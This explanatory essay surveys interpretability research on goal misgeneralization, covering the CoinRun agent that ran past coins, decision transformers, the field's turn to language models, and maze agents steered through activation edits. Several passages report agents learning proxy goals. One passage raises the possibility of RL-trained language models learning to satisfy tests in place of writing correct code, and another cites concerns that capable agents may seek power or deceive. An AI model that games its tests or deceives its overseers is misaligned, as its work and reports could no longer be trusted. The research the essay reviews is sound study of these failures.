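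In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem placed at random, so position was no longer a cue. It then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. Either choice was consistent with the training, in which the rewarded object was always both yellow and a gem, but going to the star would be a failure if the designer wanted the agent to collect gems.

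In the third game, the agent collected keys, used them to open chests, and got a reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, which made keys the bottleneck, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Koch and colleagues described the goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but the behaviour they reported doesn't clearly rule out adamShimi's suggestion, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests".

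The researchers used "goal" to mean only a description that helps predict what the agent does. In the later version of the paper, they tested their formal definition on scripted paths through a small grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a goal-seeker produced a path that headed for the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and a 0.07 probability for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The formula can therefore distinguish clear cases, but none of these paths came from trained networks.

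### What the 2020 tools showed on the changed levels

jbkjr and Langosco wanted to know whether the value function still rated the coin highly while the policy ignored it, or whether both ignored it. They applied the 2020 tools to levels with moved coins, and the coin generally no longer got any positive attribution. They also recomputed the features from play on these levels. In the original analysis one feature had clearly picked out coins. Now several features had coins in their example images, some mixed with buzzsaws and others with colored ground.

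They called these results "somewhat inconclusive". The network's response to coins seemed to depend on the surroundings, but they couldn't tell exactly how. A plot of the value estimate over one episode was easier to read. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the 2020 study, replied in the comments. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the interpretability results. The two groups had used different versions of CoinRun. His network had trained on the original game, which has speed markers that the Procgen version lacks, so the changed levels were less familiar to the network than the team may have realized. The missing markers could matter especially for this question, because the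 coin feature had also responded to one of them.

The team had also used the changed levels both to select the features and to compute the attributions. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and computing only the attributions on the changed ones, because the coin feature might still affect the value function on the changed levels, but too weakly to be selected. If its effect really had shrunk, the earlier layers might be detecting the moved coin less strongly, or the later layers might be giving that detection less weight. He thought it was probably both.

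Finally, he pointed out that the example images show only the inputs that activate a feature most, so coins may appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins little weight. He thought the same had happened in his own study, where all the examples for one feature contained buzzsaws but the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

The later version of the paper has a test that avoids most of these problems. Koch and colleagues averaged their agent's value estimate over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They didn't have to select features for this test, and their agent had trained on the Procgen version. However, they tested their own agent, so the result doesn't settle what the coin feature did in the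 2020 network.

### A coin and a wall that always appear together

The 2020 group's own example of split credit, in which a coin and a long wall at the end of a level together raise the value estimate by 2 percentage points, was already a warning about this. Let $C$ be 1 if a coin is visible and 0 otherwise, and let $W$ be the same for the wall. The network might add

$$w_C\,C + w_W\,W, \qquad w_C + w_W = 2.$$

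In training, $C$ and $W$ are always equal, so any two weights that sum to 2 predict the reward equally well. The table compares the group's two splits with two other possibilities: a network that responds only to the wall, and one that adds 2 points only when it detects both objects.

| Rule | Attribution to coin in training | Attribution to wall in training | Effect of a coin far from the wall | Drop if the coin is deleted from a training image |
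|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for coin, 1 for wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 for coin, −1 for wall | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 for wall only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only for both together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rule that requires both objects adds $2CW$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as $C$ and $W$ rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to $C$ is $2W$, which averages 1, so the coin gets a credit of 1 point. It gets the same credit in a network that adds 1 for a coin and 1 for a wall. But if the coin moves away from the wall, it still adds 1 point in this second network and adds nothing in the first. Both attributions are correct for the training images, and neither shows how many points the coin would add elsewhere.

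The last column is more encouraging for interpretability, because deleting the coin from an ordinary training image gives a different result for each of the four rules. In this toy case, an intervention could therefore identify the rule without anyone moving the coin. Results from a real network would be less clear. For instance, after the group tried to remove the buzzsaw feature, the agent still had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

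### Why the value function need not determine the policy

Even a complete account of the value function would not have been enough to predict what the agent would do. The agent is an actor-critic agent, so it chooses its moves from the policy alone, and deleting the value function after training would not change how it plays. In a Q-network, by contrast, the value estimates do determine the moves.

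The value function affects the policy during training. In the simplest version, the algorithm makes a move more likely if the move's reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, $r + \gamma V(s')$, exceeds the earlier estimate, $V(s)$. The algorithm makes these corrections only in situations that come up in training. In a new situation, the policy and the value function each extrapolate from what they learned, and they need not agree.

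A value function predicts future reward. In the training levels, seeing a coin meant that reward was close, so detecting coins would help the network predict reward even if the policy never used them to choose actions.

Koch and colleagues showed that the agent's policy can conflict with its value function by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training. An agent acting on that estimate would have stopped there or come back, but this one kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The researchers concluded that the value function rated reaching the wall highly, the policy had learned to move right, and neither matched the reward, which was for the coin. They called what the policy had learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

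This makes it harder to say what the agent's real goal was. "Get to the end of the level" describes its behaviour well as long as the wall is solid, but "move right" describes it better when the agent can pass through the wall. Whether moving right counts as a goal or just a habit depends on how strictly one defines "goal".

### What went wrong?

The agent could learn the wrong thing because nothing in its training data favoured the coin over the end of the level. Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to guess which one the designers meant, but they reply that realistic tasks are also likely to have proxies that track the reward in training and later stop doing so. Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply the missing information by letting an agent explore 50 changed levels without reward. Their method produced two candidate reward functions, roughly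 "get the coin" and "go right". After a person picked the correct one and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels. The method is proprietary, the researchers include staff of the company that developed it, and they tested it on this one game.

However, missing data can't fully explain why the 2020 analysis gave no warning. The training levels were consistent with more than one goal, but the trained network had already learned one behaviour, and analysing its weights could in principle have revealed the cause, which was contained in them.

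There is little evidence that the attribution method gave wrong answers on the levels where the 2020 group used it. The buzzsaw edits showed that it was incomplete, and the results on moved coins are hard to interpret for the reasons Hilton gave. The larger mistake would be to infer that the agent seeks the coin from the fact that the coin raises the value estimate. That inference holds only if the coin also raises the estimate away from the end wall and the policy acts on the estimate. In Koch and colleagues' agent, the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, and the policy did not follow the value function. The 2020 study's edits concerned only hazards, and it tested neither condition.

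A similar edit might have given a warning. If the group had removed the coin feature and the agent had still completed ordinary levels as reliably as before, that would have suggested that the policy didn't need the coin, though the edit might also have missed another coin detector. Making the coin invisible on ordinary levels would have been a cleaner test. But a researcher would have to suspect that the agent wasn't relying on the coin before trying either test, and could then just move the coin and watch what the agent did.

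Supporters of work on small agents can point out that the game made the error easy to expose, because researchers knew the reward exactly, could move the coin with a small change to the game, and could train a new agent in about a day. Critics can answer that researchers exposed the error by watching the agent, and that the interpretability tools gave an ambiguous account of it afterwards.

### Has anyone predicted the failure from the inside?

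A limited search of later preprints found no study that examined a CoinRun network's internals and predicted, before anyone moved the coin, that the agent would ignore it. The closest work, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and some of its methods used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but these methods asked only after the agent had already made mistakes.

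When Trinh and Nguyen looked into why, their results suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. This is hard to reconcile with the coin feature from 2020, though the two studies examined different networks, and one may have learned to detect coins while the other did not. If the result is right, it could have supported a prediction that the agent was not pursuing the coin, because an agent whose network holds no information about the coin can't steer towards it. But Trinh and Nguyen were studying a failure that researchers already knew about.

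Reading a policy in advance has worked in a much simpler case. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that solved a grid world with lava and a fixed goal. Its policy was a small decision tree, a list of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A person reading the tree could see that the agent had learned to solve only that layout, not to reach the goal in general, and the agent could then be retrained on randomized layouts. But this policy was readable because the method built it as a tree from the start, so the result doesn't show how to read a convolutional network.

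Another approach is to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained, without examining its internals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by comparing agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

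## Why did the field turn to language models after 2020?

The CoinRun study came out in November 2020, shortly before many interpretability researchers turned to language models. Most of them had been working on image models, and few had ever worked on agents. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that "machine learning" then mostly meant computer vision. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences.

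Chris Olah, a co-author of the CoinRun study, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" that year to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which were meeting growing scepticism. He and his colleagues at OpenAI looked for circuits, groups of a network's parts that together carry out one piece of its computation. Their Circuits series (March 2020 to April 2021) was about networks that process images.

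### From images to text

In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. It was a transformer, an architecture in which components called attention heads move information between positions in a text. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many researchers changed fields in the excitement over GPT-3 and similar models, and the Circuits work switched to language in 2021.

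Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when he and Olah left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction and "crucially, focused it on LLM's". In 2021 they developed some of the mathematics and software they needed, and soon found mechanisms in the models for copying text and matching patterns.

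The best known of these mechanisms is the induction head, which Anthropic's researchers described in papers of December 2021 and March 2022. When a model has read "ABABA", attention heads in two layers together find an earlier "A" and the letter after it, so the model predicts "B". The researchers worked this out in models with only two layers, then found heads that behaved the same way in models with up to 13 billion weights. So the turn to language models began with toy models, and its first success was a finding that carried over from small networks to larger ones. But all of these networks were transformers trained to predict text, and a maze agent has much less in common with a large language model than the small transformers do.

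Some researchers were already studying language models before 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a community that had been analysing language networks since about 2016 and had its own popular workshop from 2018. They say that mechanistic interpretability researchers began studying language models without engaging with this community.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Researchers mostly justified the turn by the importance of language models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites growing concern about the safety and reliability of models that people increasingly use but poorly understand. Amodei makes a similar case for current work because he expects these systems to be central to the economy and national security. However, he explains the 2021 decision only by saying that language was an emerging area. He doesn't compare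 language models with game-playing agents, and neither source claims that researchers had tried agents and found them unhelpful.

Other explanations are inferences. One is that GPT-3 excited researchers, and another is that each new tool or course made it easier for the next person to work on transformers. Nanda released TransformerLens, a software library for recording and editing the activations of GPT-style models, and wrote guides for beginners. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily think the field is the study of transformers. They also argue that money and social ties gave language researchers an incentive to adopt the "mechanistic" label. It's harder to show that funding kept people away from agents, because the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism community, paid for some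 of the agent research described below.

A limited search found no count of interpretability papers by type of model, so the size of the shift is uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers developed and tested the methods it surveys mostly on transformer language models. But transformers are the survey's main subject, so this isn't an independent measure of the shift.

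### Why transformers suited the methods

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A researcher can replace a single word in a prompt and see which activations change the answer. When a game-playing agent's input is pixels, even a small change to the scene can alter much of that input.

The architecture also makes it easy to divide up the output. Each attention head and each feed-forward layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Leaving out some normalization steps, the model's score for a possible next token $k$ is

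$$\ell_k = u_k \cdot \Big(x_0 + \sum_i c_i\Big),$$

where $x_0$ represents the current token, $c_i$ is what component $i$ adds, and $u_k$ is a fixed vector for token $k$. So component $i$ contributes exactly $u_k \cdot c_i$ to the score. This counts only its direct effect, since a component can also change what later components do.

Because most language models shared the transformer design, researchers could reuse code written for one model on another. Developers had also released models such as GPT-2 in several sizes, so a researcher could form a hypothesis on a small model and check it on a larger one. The closest equivalent for agents, the Atari collection by Such and colleagues, did not offer a similar range of sizes.

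Some of this advantage came from the turn to language models itself. Circuit analysis began on convolutional networks, and Barez and colleagues point out that researchers later designed many techniques specifically for transformer components. Some of these techniques have since worked on other architectures, with varying success.

### Nanda's open problems

In December 2022, Neel Nanda, a co-author of Anthropic's early transformer papers, began a series of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The ninth, *200 COP in MI*, was about reinforcement learning. He thought it "pretty obvious" that progress in reverse-engineering agents would be important. He wrote that dangerous behaviour is particularly likely if developers train systems of human ability or beyond to find creative ways of getting reward, because the systems may learn to seek power or deceive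 people as a means to their goals. Much alignment research speculated about this or drew inferences from behaviour. Nanda wanted to know what was happening inside the networks, including whether agents modelled their environment or relied on a big bundle of learned rules of thumb, and whether they ever simulated other agents.

He was less sure that anyone could answer these questions. He had seen little work on reverse-engineering agents and named only two main attempts, the CoinRun study and a study of the chess program AlphaZero, though he added that this wasn't a thorough review. He expected agents to be harder than ordinary networks, and he worried particularly about how they learn. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, whereas an agent's actions determine what it sees next. The first step of a plan may be worth taking only if the agent will also take the later steps, so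 whether a move is good depends on behaviour that is still changing.

Nanda also guessed that training leaves "vestigial organs", circuits that helped the agent early on but no longer matter. He proposed training a second network to copy a finished agent, reverse-engineering the copy, and then looking for the same circuits in the original.

He thought reinforcement learning was plausibly a bad first project for people new to the field, because it had extra complications and less earlier work to build on, but he told anyone excited about it not to be put off. The advice was reasonable, but it could have prolonged the shortage of work by steering newcomers away. It is unknown how many people followed it.

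Researchers did take up several of his 21 problems, though not always because of his list:

- He asked for an explanation of one of the known cases of goal misgeneralization. By early 2023 a team supervised by Alex Turner was studying the maze agents that ignored relocated cheese.
- He asked for evidence for or against planning in a kind of model-free agent that DeepMind had studied. Taufeeque and colleagues worked on this in Sokoban in 2024, and a post about planning in Sokoban from that July links to his list.
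- He recommended Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, which other researchers later examined.
- He included four problems about language models trained on human feedback, and a post from April 2023 that explores such models also links to the list.

He also suggested building on the CoinRun techniques to predict the agent's misgeneralization, which no known study has done.

### Decision transformers

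Another problem on the list offered a way to bring the two lines of research together. Nanda asked whether the methods for analysing transformer circuits would work on a decision transformer. This kind of network comes from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which recast reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. The network learns to predict the next action from recordings of play, represented as a repeating sequence of reward still to come, observation and action. When a user specifies a reward, the network produces the kind of actions that went with that reward in the recordings.

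In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) tried to interpret a small game-playing agent, partly because Nanda had endorsed an early description of the project. Joseph Bloom, who did most of the work, used a small grid with a fixed goal square and obstacles that moved at random. If the agent hit an obstacle or a wall, it lost a point and the episode ended. He trained an ordinary agent by reinforcement learning, then trained a decision transformer on its recorded games. The network he analysed had one layer and two attention heads, and received only the current observation and the requested reward. He removed the normalization steps so that he could calculate how much each part of the network contributed to the score for each action.

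When Bloom asked for a reward of 0.9, the network avoided obstacles and went to the goal. When he asked for 0, it avoided both obstacles and the goal, and when he asked for −1, it avoided only the goal. He then disabled one part at a time by replacing its output with its average. Disabling one attention head made the network hit obstacles even when he asked for 0.9. Disabling the other made it enter the goal from above when he asked for −1, but it still did not enter from the left. It did so when he disabled the feed-forward layer instead. More than one mechanism therefore kept the network away from the goal, though someone who had tested only the approach from above could have thought there was just one.

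The simple input made it possible to follow some of the arithmetic. Each square had one code for the object on it and another for its color. For the square directly ahead, the input layer's contribution to moving forward rather than turning right was roughly 0.27 times the object code minus 0.742 times the color code.

| Square ahead | Object code | Color code | Push towards moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
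| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

These two numbers alone steered the network away from walls and towards the goal, but they hardly distinguished an obstacle from an empty square, so the network needed an attention head to avoid obstacles. Other squares in view also had effects, which Bloom didn't fully understand. The network received the codes as quantities, although they were only labels, so an obstacle gave an input three quarters as large as the goal's. Bloom blamed this for a fault in earlier versions, which avoided the goal as well as the obstacles.

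Bloom called his analysis a proof of concept and only weak evidence that the methods would work on more complicated decision transformers. He had also chosen the training settings to make the network as interpretable as possible. In the comments, Turner described the maze network his team was studying, which had sixteen convolutional layers and took pixels as input. The team couldn't split its output into contributions from attention heads the way Bloom had.

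Bloom hoped that decision transformers would give researchers a middle ground between networks that do simple arithmetic and large language models. A follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023), lists what decision transformers share with language models. Both are transformers that learn to predict the next token, and developers can train both broadly before refining them. Bloom acknowledged that decision transformers might still be no use for understanding language models.

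Bloom's new network was much harder to interpret because it had three layers, two more than his earlier one, and a memory of nine time steps. It had to see a ball or a key at the start of a corridor, then walk to the matching object at the other end. In one of the four possible layouts, it turned around to look at the first object again before choosing. This suggested that it had lost the information about which object it had seen. But when Bloom asked for a reward of 0 in the same situation, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it seemed to have the information after all. He had not yet explained this or worked out any of the network's circuits.

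Decision transformers also learn by imitating an agent, not from reward. This matters to the dispute because, if reinforcement learning gives an agent a goal or a search procedure, a network that copies its moves might produce them in some other way. Nanda's copying proposal allowed for this by going back to the original agent. Bloom planned to compare his network's action preferences with those of the agent it imitated, but had not done so.

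### Reinforcement learning returns

By 2022, developers were already using reinforcement learning to train language models. They collected people's judgements of a model's answers, trained a second network to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the reward. But most of a model's ability came from learning to predict text, and the later reinforcement learning mainly shaped how it answered.

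That changed with OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and reported that results kept improving with more of this training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training in some detail. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, and rewarded it mainly for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. By 2026 developers were also training frontier language models to act with tools. Much like a game-playing agent, such a model might repeatedly run a command, read the result and choose its next command, with a reward for completing the task.

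On one reading of this history, studying agents now means studying language models. Reinforcement learning now helps to shape the most influential systems, as expected under the influence argument, but researchers can study those systems directly. Researchers now also have some of the conveniences of a game. In a programming task with automatic tests, the developer knows exactly what earns reward and can change the task and run it again. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so outside researchers can edit its activations.

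The other reading is that the questions researchers first asked about small agents now apply to the language models that matter most. A language model that gets a reward whenever its code passes the tests could learn to write correct code or to satisfy the tests, and both earn full reward as long as the tests catch every error. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could have learned to reach the coin or the wall. Researchers could easily retrain that agent with the coin in a different place, but very few people can retrain a frontier model to see what a different reward would produce.

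Large models also bring technical problems. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Barez and colleagues explain that editing such a model's activations can change which subnetworks the later layers use, so it's hard to tell what the edit itself did. DeepSeek also released smaller models based on R1, but it trained them to imitate R1's answers without further reinforcement learning, so they have the same limitation as Bloom's decision transformers.

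Tools don't all carry over, either. The 2020 CoinRun analysis was mostly of the value function, and the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1 has none. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm makes answer $i$ more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The average of the group takes the place of the critic's estimate. Anyone looking for a goal in such a model has to look in the policy.

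How training starts also affects how useful small agents are as a testbed. A small agent usually starts from random weights, so any goals or plans it has must have formed while it was learning from reward. A language model first learns from text about people who have goals and make plans, and reinforcement learning may then strengthen or combine what it has learned. A small network that first imitated recorded play and then learned from reward would be a closer match. Bloom proposed this as a future project in 2023, but neither of the networks he had analysed had gone through the second stage.

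Researchers can also ask the question about language models directly, as in the title of *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). The interpretability chapter of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from language models, and describes extending the methods to systems of several agents trained by reinforcement learning as work still to be done.

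## What did maze agents show about learned goals?

The 2020 CoinRun analysis found a coin detector in an agent that turned out to run past coins. Alex Turner's team looked for something closer to a goal in one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. The main account of the work is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). An earlier forum post with the same title, by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), has more on the methods and readers' objections.

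The team started from an idea it calls shard theory. The theory predicts that reinforcement learning gives an agent several goals, each of which becomes active in situations like those where the agent earned reward in training.

### When does the agent go to the cheese?

The agent is a mouse in a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares. Its network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and at every step it receives an image of the whole maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, the first with the cheese always in the top right square, the second with it somewhere in the top right 2 by 2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. The first two networks did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. Turner's team mostly studied the fifth, which sometimes pursued cheese outside that area.

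This agent's mistake is odder than the CoinRun agent's, because its wrong goal would not always have earned the reward in training. A mouse that ran to the corner and stopped there would often have missed cheese a few squares away. A commenter on the forum post argues that "go to the corner" therefore never maximized this agent's training reward. So the usual explanation, that both goals earned the same reward in training, doesn't fully account for the mistake.

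The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and then fork. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes that had such a fork and had the cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers then tried to predict its choice from three distances using logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements.

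| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| All except fork to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| All except fork to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner best predicted its choice. In one maze the agent went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, and in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from it.

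Mini and colleagues attached some importance to the last row. If an agent only maximized discounted reward, its choices would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, so an effect of straight-line distance suggests that cheese attracts the mouse partly by looking close. The evidence for this is thin. Leaving out straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and the two measures of the distance from fork to cheese are strongly correlated (0.886). When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, the effect was absent in three and had the wrong sign in a fourth. They also acknowledged in the comments that straight-line distance sometimes had no predictive power in a second set of mazes.

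The broader finding, that the cheese's location affects whether the agent goes to it, is more secure. But the agent doesn't always end up at the cheese or the corner. In some mazes it settled on the right-hand side, well below the corner, and the team said it had at first wrongly dismissed these cases as exceptions.

### Which activations track the cheese?

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked through these grids by eye and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved when the cheese was moved. One of them, channel 55, was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere.

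To test whether the agent used this information, they overwrote the 11 channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, and activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

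The 11% would have been close to zero if the channels carried only the location of the cheese, so they must carry something else as well. A second measure, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, was less favourable. The swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% for cheese in a random place and 0.88% for cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Changing the location therefore increased the effect only for the cheese channels, and most of their effect remained when the location was the same. The researchers called this somewhat weaker than they had expected. They suggested that they might have picked unusually influential channels, and that an average over all squares hides large changes at a few important ones.

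### Steering the mouse with one activation

In one experiment, researchers changed only one activation out of 32,768, setting a single point in channel 55 to 5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

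where $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ are the moves on the direct route to the target, $s_i$ is the situation before each move, and $\pi$ is the policy. This is an average probability per step, which makes short and long routes comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes it came to 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

Those numbers are not success rates. A mouse that made the correct move with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step route without a wrong or wasted move only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after wandering. When a commenter asked for success rates in the largest mazes, a member of the team guessed 50% for targets in the top left and 14% for the bottom right, and said that nobody had calculated them. The edits worked best near the route to the top right corner. They also raised the probability of reaching squares further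 away, but from a lower starting point.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found. The CoinRun group had reached a similar conclusion about buzzsaws.

### The cheese vector

Turner's first idea had been simpler. The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The result is the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector whenever the network chose a move:

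$$A'(s) = A(s) - \big(A_{\text{cheese}}(s_0) - A_{\text{none}}(s_0)\big).$$

Here $A(s)$ is the layer's activations with the mouse at $s$, and $s_0$ is the starting square. At the start, the formula trivially gives the exact activations for a maze without cheese. Everywhere else, the correction was calculated for a different position, so the network was not guaranteed to behave sensibly.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse substantially less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behavior incoherent, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the network. But adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more.

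Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector might hide the cheese from the mouse. If the mouse already detects cheese well, a stronger signal wouldn't help, which would explain why adding the vector had no effect. The explanation also implies that a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The researchers found that it transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In several mazes, subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the image. In a few it didn't, so the explanation is a good approximation but incomplete.

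A commenter argued that subtracting the cheese from the image's pixels would delete it, and that the same operation should have much the same effect in any later layer where the network is still identifying what is in the image. On this account, the edited mouse still pursues cheese but no longer detects any.

The team also made a vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a copy in which the open path reached further up. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. Turner reported that combining the two vectors made the mouse ignore cheese and drew it more strongly to the corner. Researchers soon tried the same kind of subtraction on language models.

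### A goal, or a signal about where the cheese is?

Mini and colleagues say that they found representations of goals and that the network pursues several goals depending on context. A reader of the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. If someone texts a friend the wrong address for a party, the friend will go to the wrong house but will still want to go to the party.

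The objection can be put in terms of the policy. Let $c(o)$ be the network's map of where the cheese is, given the image $o$, and let $m(o)$ be everything else it extracts from the image. Then

$$\pi(a\mid o) = g\big(a, c(o), m(o)\big),$$

and the retargeting edits change $c$. The function $g$ might search for a route to the marked square. It might also be a set of rules like "take the turning that leads to the mark if the mark is near, and otherwise keep heading up and right". Either way, moving the mark moves the mouse. So these edits show that the decision depends on $c$ but reveal little about $g$, where anything like a goal would have to be. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of the channels.

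The team first replied that every motivation must be built from parts that aren't motivations, so a channel that attracts the mouse to wherever the cheese is belongs to a cheese-seeking motivation even if, on its own, it only marks a location. That is a reasonable way to use the word "motivation", but it makes the claim weaker than it sounds, since any detector that influences an agent's movements would count as part of one. The team also replied that different cheese channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under different conditions. Channel 42, for instance, had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. A plain detector shared by the whole network wouldn't obviously behave like that, but the team offered these differences between channels as a preliminary observation, and the paper does not measure them.

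The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent, because the effect of a false belief is harder to predict when the agent's plans are complicated. The team agreed, and was more interested in learning how training shapes goals than in steering advanced systems this way.

A student project on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), provides better evidence for the "bundle of rules" reading. It examined the last convolutional layer, much closer to the output, where several channels seemed to represent directions. When channel 121 was strongly active the mouse went up, and when channel 73 was strongly active it went right.

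When the cheese was in its usual training area, these signals almost always pointed to it. When the cheese was elsewhere, they often pointed to the corner, and the mouse followed them anyway. At forks where channel 73 was strongly active, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but that was the way to the cheese in only about a third of cases. The student then switched off channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where the channel's "go up" signal is usually wrong. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%.

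The student hypothesized that many components each push toward a move and the last layers add up the pushes. An agent could work this way without representing a goal. But an agent that has a goal and plans a route to it must also turn its decision into a direction at some point, so finding direction signals near the output can't rule out a goal. The explanations with and without a goal would have to differ on why the components sometimes point to the corner, and the project did not establish why they do.

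The failures of retargeting are more informative. The network does much better near the routes it used in training, whereas a general route-finder with a replaceable target should do about as well for the bottom right as for the top left. This looks more like a local pull towards cheese competing with a strong habit of heading for the corner. Shard theorists would describe the pull and the habit as two goals, and others would describe them as two heuristics. The experiments so far fit both descriptions, and none shows the network comparing candidate routes, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer would require.

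### Do other studies find the same thing?

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same collection and confirmed the pull towards the corner in a handful of mazes. In a maze with no cheese, the agent went up with over 80% probability. In another maze, where the way forward was to the left, it went left with 96% probability, so it was not simply following a rule to go up.

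They also tested whether the corner is a subgoal that the mouse visits on its way to the cheese. If it is, a mouse already in the corner should head for the cheese. In their test maze, the mouse moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. This is evidence against the subgoal idea, but one maze isn't enough to rule it out.

Trim and Grayston's search for the cheese inside the network was inconclusive. They examined the channels of two early layers one at a time and found none that responded specifically to cheese. The cheese did stand out when they grouped the positions in the first layer by their activations across all the channels, so a combination of channels can carry information that no single channel shows. The same method gave no clear result for the deeper layer that contains channel 55. They edited no activations, so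 they neither reproduced the retargeting nor cast doubt on it.

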